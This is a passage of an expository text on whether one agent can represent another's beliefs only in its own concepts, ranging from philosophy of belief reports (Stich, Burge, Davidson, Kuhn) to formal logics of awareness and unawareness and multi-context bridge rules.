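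4. `Join` combines this concept with Mike's concept of the water, and `B` relates Mike to the resulting thought.

If Mike really is thinking about vapour, the program uses a different formula, in which `Idea(mike, vapour)` and `Idea(mike, expel)` are separate parts of his thought. The program can therefore distinguish the two beliefs.

Wrapping the definition in a lambda expression doesn't help in ordinary modal logic. The formula `B(mike, (λu. ∃v (vapour(v) ∧ expel(u, v)))(w))` still attributes thoughts of vapour to Mike, because the logic has no equivalent of `Idea` to separate the program's description of the property from Mike's concept of it.

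The remedy assumes that Mike has a standard concept of whatever property the program describes. This is reasonable for boiling, but less reasonable when the property comes from the program's own account of belief. To represent George's belief that Mike believes that Mary is clever, the program treats Mike's belief as a relation between Mike, cleverness and Mary, and attributes a concept of this relation to George. If George thinks that Mike believes that Mary is clever and Sally is tall, he needs a concept of another relation, between Mike, cleverness, Mary, tallness and Sally. Longer beliefs require more relations, so the program attributes an unlimited number of increasingly obscure concepts to George.

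Barnden therefore considered leaving the account of belief unwrapped. The program would then represent George as thinking that Mike puts together his ideas of Mary and cleverness. Barnden thought this was more accurate than attributing Creary's functions or quoted formulas to George, but did not decide whether it was reasonable. He also expected the new functions to make the system considerably more complicated to put on a firm technical footing.

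The remaining remedy is to quote the sentence after "that" instead of translating it. The program would represent "Mike believes that the water is boiling" roughly as "Mike has stored whatever he would store on hearing the sentence 'The water is boiling'". Because the embedded sentence stays in English, the program doesn't have to decide whether Mike thinks about mist, vapour or neither. If Mike believes that George believes the water is boiling, the program quotes the whole sentence "George believes that the water is boiling" without analysing George's belief.

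Barnden makes the same point about translation between human languages. The logician Alonzo Church had discussed translating a belief report containing "fortnight" into German using a phrase that means a period of two weeks. Barnden objects that this may attribute a thought about weeks to someone who has no such thought. In his view, the most accurate translation would quote the original English, even if its readers knew no English.

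As the translation example suggests, this more accurate representation is less informative. To predict what Mike will do, the program needs a separate theory of how he interprets sentences. Barnden replies that we don't expect an account of what "Halley's comet is a hundred million miles from Earth" means to establish whether the comet is visible. This is a fair defence of a theory of meaning, but a program that deals with Mike still has to predict what he will do. If it assumes that he interprets sentences as it does, it again makes an imputation that may be wrong.

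Barnden's version of this remedy also does not account for pronouns or context, and it applies only to believers who use a natural language. It is less suitable for beliefs that a program infers from watching people, because there is no sentence to quote.

### What a simple symbol can fix

A program with a symbol for boiling can store `B(mike, boiling(w))` and keep the definition "water boils if and only if it forcibly expels vapour" as a separate belief of its own. It can use the definition to reason about kettles, and apply it to Mike's beliefs only if it has evidence that he thinks about boiling in this way. The boiling example therefore reveals a fault in programs that have the definition but no symbol, but it doesn't show that every representation of another's belief distorts that belief.

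On the possible-worlds reading of `B`, the modeller must add the symbol and also include worlds where the definition is false, because this reading makes believers logically omniscient.

Barnden's argument assumes that the words after "that" in a belief report match the structure of the believer's thought. *Belief or consequences* proposes instead that the reported proposition need only be inferable from something the person believes. On such a view, it might be true to say that the preoccupied Mike believes there is a mist, because this follows from what he believes about the water. But the program would still be wrong to expect him to move the painting, since he hasn't concluded that there is a mist.

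Chalupsky and Shapiro argue more generally that Cassie can't avoid imputation. A simple symbol for boiling does not answer that argument, because the symbol would still be hers. But the boiling example doesn't prove the argument either, since it depends on a definition she could do without.

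## The argument that others' beliefs can only be represented in one's own concepts

The own-concepts claim covers every representation of another's belief, however simple its symbols, so it needs a more general argument than Barnden's boiling example. With A as the representer and B as the believer, the argument runs:

1. To represent what B believes, A needs something in A's own mind that specifies the content of B's belief.
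2. Whatever A has in mind specifies that content only through A's concepts.
3. Where B's concepts differ from A's, a specification through A's concepts does not give the belief as B has it.

Therefore, where their concepts differ, A's representation of B's belief is at best approximate.

### A truism and a substantive claim

The argument is easy to confuse with the truism that whatever A thinks with belongs to A. Cassie's belief space for Oscar, for example, consists of her own nodes because it is part of her network. Quine made the similar point in *Word and Object* that a philosopher cannot examine one conceptual scheme, or system of concepts for describing the world, without having some conceptual scheme to work in. The web page *Willard V. Quine on Objectivity* reproduces the passage.

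The truism puts no limit on what A can represent. If A and B each own a copy of the same novel, A reads only A's copy but still reads the same story as B. Likewise, A's concept of rain can be A's own and still be the same concept as B's. The substantive claim is that A cannot represent some of B's beliefs. A may lack a needed concept only for now, as a young child lacks the concept of inflation, or may never be able to acquire it.

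The phrase "as B has it" in premise 3 also limits the argument to reports meant to give the believer's own way of thinking, as de dicto reports are. *Two Concepts of Belief* (1999) calls this the "intentional" use of belief reports, in which the believer would accept the report if she knew its language. It contrasts this with the "material" use, which covers what she believes "whether she knows it or not".

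Premise 3 is no objection to material reports, such as the de re report about Columbus and Castro's island. *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (Crawford 2008) describes Ralph, who is looking for the only exit from an underground car park he has never visited. His search relates him to a particular exit, although in one sense he doesn't know which exit it is. An attendant can think of it as the door behind the ticket machine and correctly represent Ralph as looking for that door, even if that description matches nothing in Ralph's mind.

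### Reports as performances

Indirect quotation reports what people say without repeating their exact words. Stich (1983), in *A Content Theory of Belief*, quotes Quine's description of it as "an essentially dramatic act". The reporter imagines being in the speaker's state of mind, then says whatever is natural in that state in the reporter's own language. Quine thought that reports of beliefs and wishes work the same way, even when they are about a mouse. Such reports can be more or less faithful, but he saw no hope of a strict standard. Reporters often don't know how much of their real situation to keep when they imagine being in another's state of mind.

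Stich turned this idea into an account of what belief reports mean. Someone who says "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury" claims that Andrea has a belief, and also performs a skit by uttering the words "lead floats on mercury" without asserting them. The word "that" refers to the skit, as it refers to a gesture in "The sergeant went like that". Stich took this treatment of "that" from the philosopher Donald Davidson. On Stich's account, the report means roughly that Andrea is in a belief state similar to the one that would typically lead the reporter to say those words sincerely.

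This account supports premise 2 because it makes the reporter's possible state of mind part of what the report means. It also supports the conclusion that reports are approximate, because it requires only that this state be similar to the other agent's.

Stich's main reason for choosing similarity over identity is that many cases lie on a continuum. In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, he gives a somewhat idealised history of Mrs T, who once worked for his family. The assassination of President McKinley in 1901 had shocked her as a young woman, and she often talked about it in her sixties. In her seventies she gradually lost her memory. Some weeks before her death, when asked what had happened to McKinley, she could still answer that he had been assassinated. But she did not know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether she herself had died.

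Nearly everyone Stich asked said that Mrs T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. She still produced the same sentence as before, and Stich supposes that her reasoning was unimpaired, but she had lost the other beliefs that once surrounded this one. Her belief gradually became less like other people's, with no particular day on which it stopped being the same as theirs.

If a person's other beliefs affect what they mean by a sentence, two people who know different things may believe slightly different things even when they accept the same sentence. Stich therefore compares beliefs in three main respects.

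| Respect | Two beliefs are similar if | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Causal pattern | They have similar links to perception, other mental states and behaviour. | A colour-blind man and a man with normal sight both say that a ball is red. |
| Surrounding beliefs | The believers hold similar beliefs about related matters. | A child and a physicist both say that E = mc². |
| Reference | The believers' words for them pick out the same things. | An American and an Englishman both say "Chicory is bitter", but use "chicory" for different plants. |

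The context determines which respect matters most. Suppose Mrs T sees her husband apparently receiving electric shocks. An experimenter tells her that she can stop them by pressing a red button if McKinley was assassinated, or a green button if he was not. If she rushes to the red button, it is hard to explain this without saying that she believes he was assassinated. On Stich's account, this report can be true here and false in a conversation about what she understands.

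### What the reporter has to think

François Recanati's chapter "The Iconicity of Metarepresentations", in the collection *Metarepresentations* (Sperber, 2000), supports premise 2 in a different way. Recanati holds that no one can entertain the thought that John believes grass is green without also entertaining the thought that grass is green. Entertaining a thought means having it in mind, whether or not one accepts it. If Recanati is right, someone with no concept of grass could not think that John believes grass is green.

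However, Recanati's explanation conflicts with the argument's conclusion. He proposes that the thought about John contains the same proposition that John believes. A's representation is therefore exact if A has the right concepts and has correctly identified what John believes, and if A lacks the concepts, A cannot have a thought of this form. A's thought is not an approximate version of John's in either case.

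Rapaport's theory of meaning supports premise 3 more directly. In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* (2002), he holds that an expression's meaning for a person is its role in that person's whole network of concepts and beliefs. When Cassie connects Oscar's word "round" to her own node for roundness, the meaning she gives it depends on the rest of her network, which differs from his.

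Rapaport added in 2003 that even reading someone's mind would probably not solve the problem. A mind-reader would still have to interpret the other person's language of thought, much as a reader has to interpret a book written in a shared language.

### Fodor and Lepore's objection to holism

Theories like Rapaport's are holistic, because they make the meaning of each expression depend on the whole system. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore object that holism has absurd consequences. If any difference between two systems changes the meaning of everything in them, no two people ever share a belief or mean the same thing by what they say, and one person never means the same thing at two different times. People also cannot change their minds, because the belief they give up is never quite the one they held before.

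Rapaport accepts that no two people mean exactly the same thing, but denies that this prevents them from communicating. Speakers negotiate meaning. A listener forms a hypothesis about what the speaker means, tests it, perhaps by asking "By X, did you mean Y?", and revises it as the conversation continues. Small misunderstandings remain, but they usually make no difference to what the speakers are trying to do.

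Rapaport discusses an example from the psychologist Jerome Bruner, in which a physicist warns her child about electricity. At first the child may know only that "electricity" is the name of something that gives shocks. As they talk, the child's concept becomes more like the mother's. The child needs to understand the word only as well as an ordinary adult does, not as well as a physicist.

Negotiation can't guarantee that two people are talking about the same subject. The mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn once overheard chemists discussing a molecular structure that puzzled them. He thought they were talking about lattices, a kind of mathematical structure, and gave them the solution in those terms. They understood his answer as chemistry, and it solved their problem. Everything each side said made sense to the other, so neither had any reason to ask what the other meant. Rapaport considers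 such differences in interpretation irrelevant as long as they have no practical effect.

This reply answers the worry about communication but leaves premise 3 in place. On this view, A's representation may never match B's belief exactly, but A does not always need an exact match.

Rapaport goes further in his reply about shared beliefs. He argues that Cassie and Oscar can both believe that Lucy is rich, even if only Oscar thinks that rich people are snobs, because their beliefs have a common core that does not depend on the rest of their networks. Similarly, he holds that the kind of isolated belief Stich discusses is still a belief, although it has only a small role. But if beliefs have such cores, A can represent at least the core of B's belief exactly, which weakens premise 3.

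The difficulty is telling when two cores are the same. Rapaport assumes that Cassie and Oscar express the belief the same way in their languages of thought. A designer can ensure this when building two programs, but nobody can check it in two people.

### Representing a belief without grasping it

Premise 1 requires A to have something in mind that specifies what B believes, but people often represent beliefs without meeting this requirement.

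A speaker can report another person's belief by quoting that person's word. Recanati (2003), in *Précis of Oratio Obliqua, Oratio Recta*, gives the example "My son Antoine believes that I am a 'philtosopher'." The word is not English, but the listener understands that the speaker has borrowed it from Antoine. A speaker could report the belief this way without knowing what Antoine means by the word.

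Stich imagines future scientists who say "Hydrogen atoms are single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers." It seems natural to report their belief in those words, though no one today understands them. On his account, reporters can do this because they imagine having learned the scientists' theory and then saying the sentence sincerely.

People can also describe a belief without stating it. Recanati contrasts "Tom stated that identical objects have all their properties in common" with "Tom stated Leibniz's Law". Both reports are about the same statement, but someone who doesn't know what Leibniz's Law is can still think the second. "B believes whatever he means by that word" works the same way.

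Finally, people can quantify over beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is "Jack believes everything Jill believes", which a speaker can assert without knowing any of Jill's beliefs. A person can even think "She believes something I cannot grasp". Anyone who says that some beliefs cannot be grasped has to represent those beliefs in this way.

A defender of the argument can reply that quotation, description and quantification pick out a belief without giving its content. Premise 1 would then apply only to representations that do give the content. The restriction is reasonable, but it weakens the conclusion. A may still be able to represent every belief B has, even if A cannot say what some of them are.

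The restriction still leaves out information that matters for prediction. Rapaport mentions a patient who carries a message from a doctor to a dentist without understanding it. The patient can predict that the dentist will believe what the doctor wrote, but not which tooth the dentist will treat.

More information can partly make up for this. Suppose A doesn't know what B means by "taboo", but has noticed that B never enters fields he calls taboo. When B says another field is taboo, A can predict that he will stay out of it. If A then learns what makes a field taboo, how long the taboo lasts and what B thinks will happen to trespassers, A is gradually acquiring the concept.

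### Concepts that belong to a community

Premise 2 assumes that A's concepts don't depend on other people. The philosopher Tyler Burge challenged this view in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). He describes a man who has had arthritis for years and comes to think that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, and he accepts the correction. We would naturally say that he had a false belief about arthritis.

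Burge then imagines that the man has the same body and inner life, but lives in a community whose members also use the word "arthritis" for ailments outside the joints. When the man in this community says that he has arthritis in his thigh, he uses the word correctly, and his belief is not about arthritis as the actual doctor understands it. Burge concludes that the content of a belief depends partly on how other people use words.

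If Burge is right, the patient and the doctor share the concept of arthritis, though the patient understands it only partly. Each can use it to represent what the other believes. Stich similarly observes that other people would say he believes wallabies are marsupials, even though he cannot tell a wallaby from other animals that look roughly like kangaroos. His community's use of the word helps to determine what his belief is about. On this view, A represents B's belief through a concept that A has, but it can be the same concept that B has.

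Some experimental evidence suggests that everyday reports do not work this way. Hewson tested people's judgments about when two beliefs are the same and found that the judgments fit a "narrow" account of belief better than the "broad" one that Stich ascribes to common sense. On a narrow account, what someone believes depends only on what is inside that person, so Burge's patient would have the same belief in both communities. The result concerns the everyday concept of belief and does not settle whether Burge's theory of content is correct.

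Deference to a community is only a partial answer to the own-concepts argument. It works only when A and B belong to the same community, or when A is willing to follow the usage of B's community. It also doesn't predict what the patient will do. Before the correction, he might rub his arthritis cream into his thigh. A doctor who assumes he understands arthritis as she does would not expect this. To predict it, she also has to represent his mistake, but she can do that with concepts she already has, such as thigh and joint.

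### Similar concepts and new concepts

Even if premise 3 is true, a representation may be good enough without giving the belief exactly as B has it. The sentence "Many people believe that Bob Smith will solve an important problem in physics" can be true even if they think of Smith in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a follower of Frege could require only that each of them thinks of him in a way suitably related to the reporter's. But it is hard to say which ways are suitably related.

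Dan Sperber, who edited the collection containing Recanati's chapter, treats resemblance as basic. In *Metarepresentations in an Evolutionary Perspective*, he proposes that one representation can stand for another that it resembles in relevant respects. On this view, A can represent B's belief with an imperfect copy, as long as it is right in those respects.

Stich points out that similarity can be a demanding standard. A gallery visitor who calls two portraits very similar is making a vague claim. If a laboratory expert compares a Rembrandt with a forgery under a microscope and calls them very similar, even an earring missing from one of them would make her wrong. Belief reports vary in strictness in the same way. When the believer is a compatriot and the exact words matter, a small change in the report can make it false.

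Similarity helps less when B's beliefs are very unlike A's. According to the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, the Nuer people believed that a cucumber used in certain sacrifices was an ox. Stich says that many people who hear this conclude that the Nuer cannot think rationally. They try to imagine someone sincerely saying that a cucumber is an ox, and the easiest way is to imagine someone whose mind no longer rejects obvious contradictions. People who read a careful account of Nuer life are less inclined to draw this conclusion, because they can imagine a whole system of beliefs in which the remark makes sense.

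The more the Nuer's system of beliefs differs from the anthropologists' own, the less confident they can be that the English words "cucumber" and "ox" express what the Nuer believe. Anthropologists therefore often keep the local term and explain at length how people use it, how it relates to other terms and what part it plays in their practices. Stich thinks no shorter description will do when a way of life is very different.

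Anthropologists who do this are learning new concepts. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn made learning central to his reply to critics in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983). He had argued that parts of some older scientific theories cannot be translated into modern terms, and his critics found it inconsistent that he then explained those theories in modern English. Kuhn answered that historians learn the older language as well as translating it. For example, many eighteenth-century chemists held that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston. No modern word or phrase can replace "phlogiston" everywhere it occurs, but historians can learn to use it together with related terms, and teach their readers to do the same.

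Kuhn's reply greatly weakens premise 3. A historian who has learned the concept of phlogiston represents the chemists' beliefs with a concept that is now the historian's own. It is still trivially true that A thinks only with A's concepts, but A can add B's concepts to them.

A holist could object that the historian's concept of phlogiston still differs from the chemists', since the historian also knows about oxygen and doesn't believe that phlogiston exists. By the same reasoning, any two phlogiston chemists who disagreed about anything would also have different concepts. Such differences exist between all believers, so they don't show that the historian is cut off from the chemists in some special way.

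### Beliefs beyond translation

Learning can't help if A can't learn some concepts. Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) casts doubt on whether there could be a language, or a set of beliefs, that we could never translate. Stich presents the argument as a dilemma. If we can translate what a group of people say, their conceptual scheme is not radically different from ours. If we can't, we have no reason to think that their sounds are speech or that they have beliefs.

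Stich also gives a contrary argument. He imagines a line of people with us at one end. Each person's beliefs differ only slightly from the next person's, but the beliefs of the person at the far end are incomprehensible to us. That person may still perceive, reason and act successfully, perhaps better than we do. Our scientific descendants may be just as hard for us to understand, and it would be parochial to say that they will have no beliefs.

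Davidson had considered a related case, in which we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. This is a good question about evidence, but it is less effective against Stich's line of people, because we can imagine joining it. If our own beliefs changed one at a time, we would have no reason at any step to think we had stopped having beliefs.

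In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argues that there could be thoughts that humans could never have. Some people can never understand Gödel's theorem or the general theory of relativity, because their minds do not develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. If everyone were like this, the theorem would still be true, although nobody could understand it. Nagel argues that we may be in the same position relative to beings with greater abilities than ours.

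Nagel's analogy makes it plausible that some agents can never represent certain beliefs, which is a strong form of the substantive claim. But the analogy relies on limits on what a mind can learn, not on the fact that A must use A's own concepts. A nine-year-old who will understand relativity at twenty must use her own concepts, and so must one who will never understand it.

Davidson's essay also raises a problem for less extreme cases, in which we can translate most of what B says. He argues that nothing forces us to decide whether the remaining differences are in B's concepts or in B's opinions. A child who says that whales are fish may have a different concept of a fish, or the usual concept and a false belief about whales. If there is no fact about which it is, there is also no fact about whether premise 3 applies to the child.

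Stich doubts that common sense can settle such disputes. Everyday ways of describing belief developed for dealing with people much like ourselves, and he thinks they give unclear or even contradictory results when applied to very different minds.

### The beliefs of animals

Animals are a harder case than the Nuer or the phlogiston chemists, because they can't teach us their words. Suppose a dog called Fido chases a squirrel down an alley, loses sight of it, and then stands at the foot of an oak, looking up and barking. We would naturally say that he believes the squirrel is in the tree.

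Stich shows that this confidence is easily lost. Fido would presumably treat a machine that looked and smelled like a squirrel the same way. He knows little about the difference between living and non-living things, and may not think of what he is chasing as an animal. Stich invents the word "furrel" for everything that Fido treats as he treats squirrels. If Fido chases a mechanical squirrel, we could say that he falsely believes it is a squirrel or correctly believes it is a furrel. The everyday concept of belief does not determine which description is right.

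Davidson went further in *Rational Animals* (1982), where he discussed a similar dog that has chased a cat and is barking up an oak, which is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, but Davidson saw no basis for choosing between these descriptions of the dog's belief. He also argued that a creature cannot have beliefs unless it understands that beliefs can be mistaken, and that this understanding requires language. He concluded that animals without language have no beliefs.

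On Stich's account, belief reports are claims of similarity, so "Fido believes that the squirrel is in the tree" is true when we only want to explain why he is barking at the tree, but false when we want to know exactly how he thinks of squirrels. Davidson's difficulty in choosing between descriptions shows that our reports of the dog's beliefs are inexact, but it doesn't follow that the dog has no beliefs. Davidson's separate argument about mistakes depends on a demanding view of what a believer must understand.

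In *Why We Can't Say What Animals Think* (2013), the philosopher Jacob Beck asks why, if animals really have thoughts, nobody can state the contents of those thoughts precisely. He argues that the best explanation is probably that animal cognition and human language have different formats, as a map and a list of sentences do. It can be hard to put everything a map shows into sentences. If Beck is right, learning more words would not be enough for us to state exactly what an animal thinks.

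If an animal's thoughts differ in format from sentences, researchers may still be able to describe them using other kinds of representation. Suppose a pigeon can tell 10 pecks from 20 but not 19 from 20. "The pigeon believes that it has pecked 20 times" is then too precise. A graph of how often the pigeon confuses each pair of numbers describes its sense of quantity better. Researchers need their own concepts of number and frequency to draw the graph, but they do not have to attribute those concepts to the pigeon.

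## Formal models of agents with different vocabularies

In a formal model, the modeller decides which concepts each agent has, whereas nobody can list a real dog's concepts. The modeller can then calculate what one agent can believe about another. Computer scientists and economists have built such models since the 1980s. The models make precise one version of the claim that an agent can represent another's beliefs only in its own concepts, the version in which the other agent has a concept that the first lacks.

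Suppose Ann and Bob are looking round a house. Bob, a surveyor, wonders whether the cellar is damp (p) and whether radon, a radioactive gas, is collecting there (q). Ann has never heard of radon, so she can wonder only about the damp. What can she believe about Bob's beliefs?

### Unaware, not unsure

Ann doesn't know whether the cellar is damp, but she can wonder about it, ask Bob, and believe that she doesn't know. She can't do any of this about radon in the cellar, because she has no concept of radon. In the survey *Awareness*, Schipper (2014) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Someone who is aware of a proposition is also aware of its negation, because thinking that there is no radon takes the same concept as thinking that there is. But someone can believe a proposition without believing its negation.

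*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern 1985) proposed a logic in which agents must be aware of a concept before they can have beliefs about it. The 1988 version keeps the possible-worlds account of belief and adds, for each agent at each world, a list of the formulas the agent is aware of. `Aware(ann, P)` is true at a world if P is on Ann's list there. Ann implicitly believes P if P is true in every world she considers possible. She explicitly believes P if P is also on her list. From here on, `B` stands for explicit belief. Much of this literature is about knowledge, but the points about vocabulary also apply to belief.

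A modeller can put any formulas on the list. It might contain only the formulas whose truth Ann can compute within a given time. Schipper suggests that it could even contain "P and Q" without "Q and P", to model someone who reads search results from the top and stops early. To model a missing concept, researchers usually add two rules:

- Ann is aware of a formula exactly when she is aware of every basic proposition in it.
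- Ann's list is the same in all of her alternatives as it is in the actual world.

The first rule alone prevents Ann from explicitly believing `B(bob, q)`, because the formula contains q and so is not on her list. She also cannot explicitly believe `¬B(bob, q)` or any longer formula that contains q.

Under these rules, the logic only partly avoids logical omniscience. Ann no longer believes theorems about radon, but she still believes every consequence of her beliefs that she has the vocabulary to express.

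Schipper also objects to implicit belief when the agent lacks a concept. It would be like Isaac Newton saying that he knew the theory of relativity but was unfortunately not aware of it. The model belongs to an outside analyst. If someone showed it to Ann, she would see q in it and become aware of q.

### Why one set of states is not enough

Economists wanted a model of unawareness without lists of sentences, in which a proposition is simply the set of states where it is true. In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that an ordinary model of this kind cannot contain any unawareness. Schipper's version of the proof needs four assumptions, which in Ann's case are:

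1. If Ann is unaware of something, she does not believe that she does not believe it.
2. Ann never believes, of a specific thing, that she is unaware of it.
3. If Ann is unaware of something, she is also unaware that she is unaware of it.
4. Ann believes whatever is true in every state.

Let U be the proposition that Ann is unaware of radon, and suppose that U is true in some state. By assumption 3, Ann is unaware of U in that state. By assumption 1, she therefore does not believe that she does not believe U. But assumption 2 means that "Ann does not believe U" is true in every state, so by assumption 4 she does believe that she does not believe U. This is a contradiction, so there is no state in which Ann is unaware of radon, or of anything else.

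The first three assumptions are plausible for someone who lacks a concept. Schipper notes that every notion of belief in the literature satisfies the fourth assumption, but it requires Ann to have an opinion about every proposition that is true in all states, whatever concepts the proposition involves. Fagin and Halpern's model avoids this requirement because two formulas can be true in exactly the same worlds while only one of them is on Ann's list.

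### Spaces with different vocabularies

In *Interactive Unawareness* (2005), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper replaced the single set of states with several separate sets, or spaces, ordered by how much their states can express. A projection maps each state in a richer space to a state in a poorer one by deleting whatever the poorer space cannot express. For example, "damp, with radon" projects to "damp" in a space that cannot express radon.

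The states an agent considers possible may lie in a less expressive space than the actual state, but never in a more expressive one. Heifetz and colleagues call this rule confinement. If all the states Ann considers possible lie in a space that cannot express facts about radon, she is unaware of radon.

Suppose Bob has tested the cellar and knows whether it is damp and whether it has radon. Ann hasn't been down there. The relevant part of the model has six states:

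| State | Ann's alternatives | Bob's alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| damp, radon | damp; dry | damp, radon |
| damp, no radon | damp; dry | damp, no radon |
| dry, radon | damp; dry | dry, radon |
| dry, no radon | damp; dry | dry, no radon |
| damp | damp; dry | damp |
| dry | damp; dry | dry |

The first four states belong to the space that can express both p and q, and the last two to the space that can express only p. The full model also has a space for q alone and one for neither. Suppose the actual state is "damp, radon".

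1. Does Ann believe that Bob has an opinion about the damp? Her alternatives are "damp" and "dry". At "damp", Bob's only alternative is "damp", so he believes p. At "dry", he believes ¬p. He has an opinion in both, so Ann believes, correctly, that he has one.
2. Does Ann believe that Bob believes there is radon? `B(bob, q)` would have to be true at both "damp" and "dry". But Bob's only alternative at "damp" is "damp" itself, where q is neither true nor false. So `B(bob, q)` is not true there, and Ann does not believe it.
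3. Does Ann believe that Bob does *not* believe there is radon? In this model, the negation of a formula is true only in states that can express the formula. `¬B(bob, q)` is therefore not true at "damp" either, and Ann does not believe this.
4. Can radon appear deeper in the nesting, for instance in what Ann believes that Bob believes that she believes? By confinement, anyone who starts at "damp" and moves to Bob's alternatives, then to Ann's, and so on, never gets back to a state that can express q. So radon cannot appear at any depth.

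Bob's only alternative is "damp, radon", and Ann's alternatives from there cannot express q, so Bob believes that Ann is unaware of radon. He can also work out that her picture of his beliefs leaves radon out.

In *A Canonical Model for Interactive Unawareness* (2006), Heifetz and colleagues state as an axiom the general principle that a person is aware of a proposition exactly when that person is aware of the proposition that another person knows it. Schipper reports that Halpern and Rêgo later proved that the spaces can describe exactly the same situations as Fagin and Halpern's lists, provided the lists obey the two rules above and each agent's alternatives divide the worlds into groups the agent cannot tell apart.

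Two agents may each be unaware of something the other is aware of. In Schipper's main example, a firm's shares are worth $100. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would lower their value by $20, but not of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. A potential buyer is aware of the innovation but not the lawsuit. The owner therefore believes the buyer has neither event in mind, because the owner can't conceive of the innovation and knows that the buyer can't conceive of the lawsuit. If the buyer offered $105, the owner could not work out the real reason for the offer.

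Confinement is a rule that the modellers chose, so these calculations show what follows from it but do not prove the own-concepts claim. The result differs from the philosophical argument's conclusion that A's representation of B's belief is "at best approximate" where their concepts differ. Ann represents Bob's belief about the damp exactly and his belief about radon not at all. The model does not allow approximation, because p means the same in every space that can express it. If Bob's concept of damp depended on a meter reading and Ann's on how a wall feels, the modeller would have to treat them either as one proposition, so that their concepts matched perfectly, or as two, so that Ann could have no beliefs about Bob's view of damp as he conceives it.

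### Believing that there is something one cannot name

In the model above, Ann cannot suspect that Bob has a notion she lacks, although people often have such suspicions. Halpern and Rêgo (2018), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, mention a family doctor who sends a patient to an oncologist. The doctor knows that the oncologist is aware of potentially helpful things that the doctor is unaware of. But the doctor can't name any of them, because naming one would require being aware of it.

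Halpern and Rêgo first presented their logic in 2006. It adds quantifiers over formulas to Fagin and Halpern's, and so distinguishes two claims:

- `B(ann, ∃x (Aware(bob, x) ∧ ¬Aware(ann, x)))`: Ann believes that Bob is aware of something that she is not aware of.
- `∃x B(ann, Aware(bob, x) ∧ ¬Aware(ann, x))`: there is a particular thing of which Ann believes this.

Quine found this difference in "Ralph believes that someone is a spy". Under the two rules for awareness, the second claim can't be true of anyone with consistent beliefs. To believe that she is unaware of q, Ann would need q on her list. Her list is the same in all of her alternatives, so she would be aware of q in all of them and could not consistently believe that she wasn't.

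The 2006 logic had a flaw, which was that Ann could never be unsure whether she was aware of everything. Every world had the same language and her list did not vary between her alternatives, so the list covered the whole language in all of them or in none. Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, removed the flaw by letting the language differ from world to world. Three worlds are enough to see how this works for Ann and Bob:

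| World | Basic propositions in its language | Ann is aware of | Bob is aware of |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | p, q | p | p, q |
| w2 | p, r | p | p, r |
| w3 | p | p | p |

Suppose Ann's alternatives are w1 and w2. In each world Bob is aware of something that Ann is not, q in w1 and r in w2, so the first claim is true. The second is false because w2 has no q and w1 has no r, so there is no single thing that Bob is aware of in both worlds and Ann is aware of in neither. If w3 is also among her alternatives, she is unsure whether Bob has any notion that she lacks.

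For Ann, q and r are only labels. Halpern and Rêgo show that exchanging the labels of propositions she is unaware of doesn't change what she believes. The number of labels does matter. Ann may believe that Bob is aware of one thing she can't conceive of, and that a third person is aware of another that neither she nor Bob can conceive of. Representing this requires a world with at least two extra labels. She can also believe that Bob *knows* a truth she can't conceive of. Her beliefs can therefore specify how many concepts she is missing and who has them, but not what those concepts are about.

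This is the formal counterpart of the earlier objection that people can quantify over beliefs they can't state. Ann's belief about Bob contains only notions she has, such as "something" and "aware", so it fits the rule that people represent others' beliefs in their own concepts. She can still act sensibly on that belief by letting Bob inspect the cellar before she buys the house, just as the doctor can refer the patient.

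Halpern and Rêgo add that an agent may collect enough partial information about a missing notion to describe and discuss it. People usually then coin a name for it and add it to their language. Halpern and Rêgo's logic does not cover this step, which Kuhn's historians take when they learn to use "phlogiston".

*Interactive Awareness of Unawareness* (Schipper, 2022) adds quantifiers to the structures with several spaces. In its example, a German hears an Inuit speaker say "Today we got muruaneq." The German does not know that muruaneq is a kind of soft, deep snow, and he cannot imagine the situations in which the sentence would be true, but he must realise that the speaker means something. Schipper gives each state a "domain of discourse", which can include propositions that the state cannot express, and the quantifiers range over these too. The German can then know that there might be something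 he is unaware of, although he never knows that he is unaware of that particular proposition.

Quantifiers make automated reasoning harder. Halpern and Rêgo prove that no program can decide, for every formula of their original logic, whether it is valid. *A Logic for Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (2014) presents a weaker logic for which such a program exists and which can still express all their motivating examples.

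### Bridge rules between languages

In all these models the agents' vocabularies are parts of one larger vocabulary. In 1994 Fausto Giunchiglia and Luciano Serafini proposed a different design, in which a system's own beliefs, its view of Ann's beliefs and its view of Ann's view of Bob's beliefs are separate theories, or contexts, each with its own language. Bridge rules allow inferences from one context to another. For instance, if the context for Ann's beliefs contains a sentence, a bridge rule lets the system conclude in its own context that Ann believes that sentence, which it refers to by name.

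Researchers later generalised the design into multi-context systems, where, as *Contextual and Possibilistic Reasoning for Coalition Formation* (2020) explains, the contexts may use different logics as well as different languages. *Symmetry Breaking for Distributed Multi-Context Systems* (2011) has an example with three contexts that have no symbol in common. Let `bob` be the context for Bob's beliefs and `ann_bob` the context for Ann's view of Bob's beliefs. A bridge rule between them might be:

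`(ann_bob: unsafe) ← (bob: radon)`

If Bob's context contains `radon`, the rule adds `unsafe` to Ann's view of his beliefs, so she takes him to believe that the cellar is unsafe.

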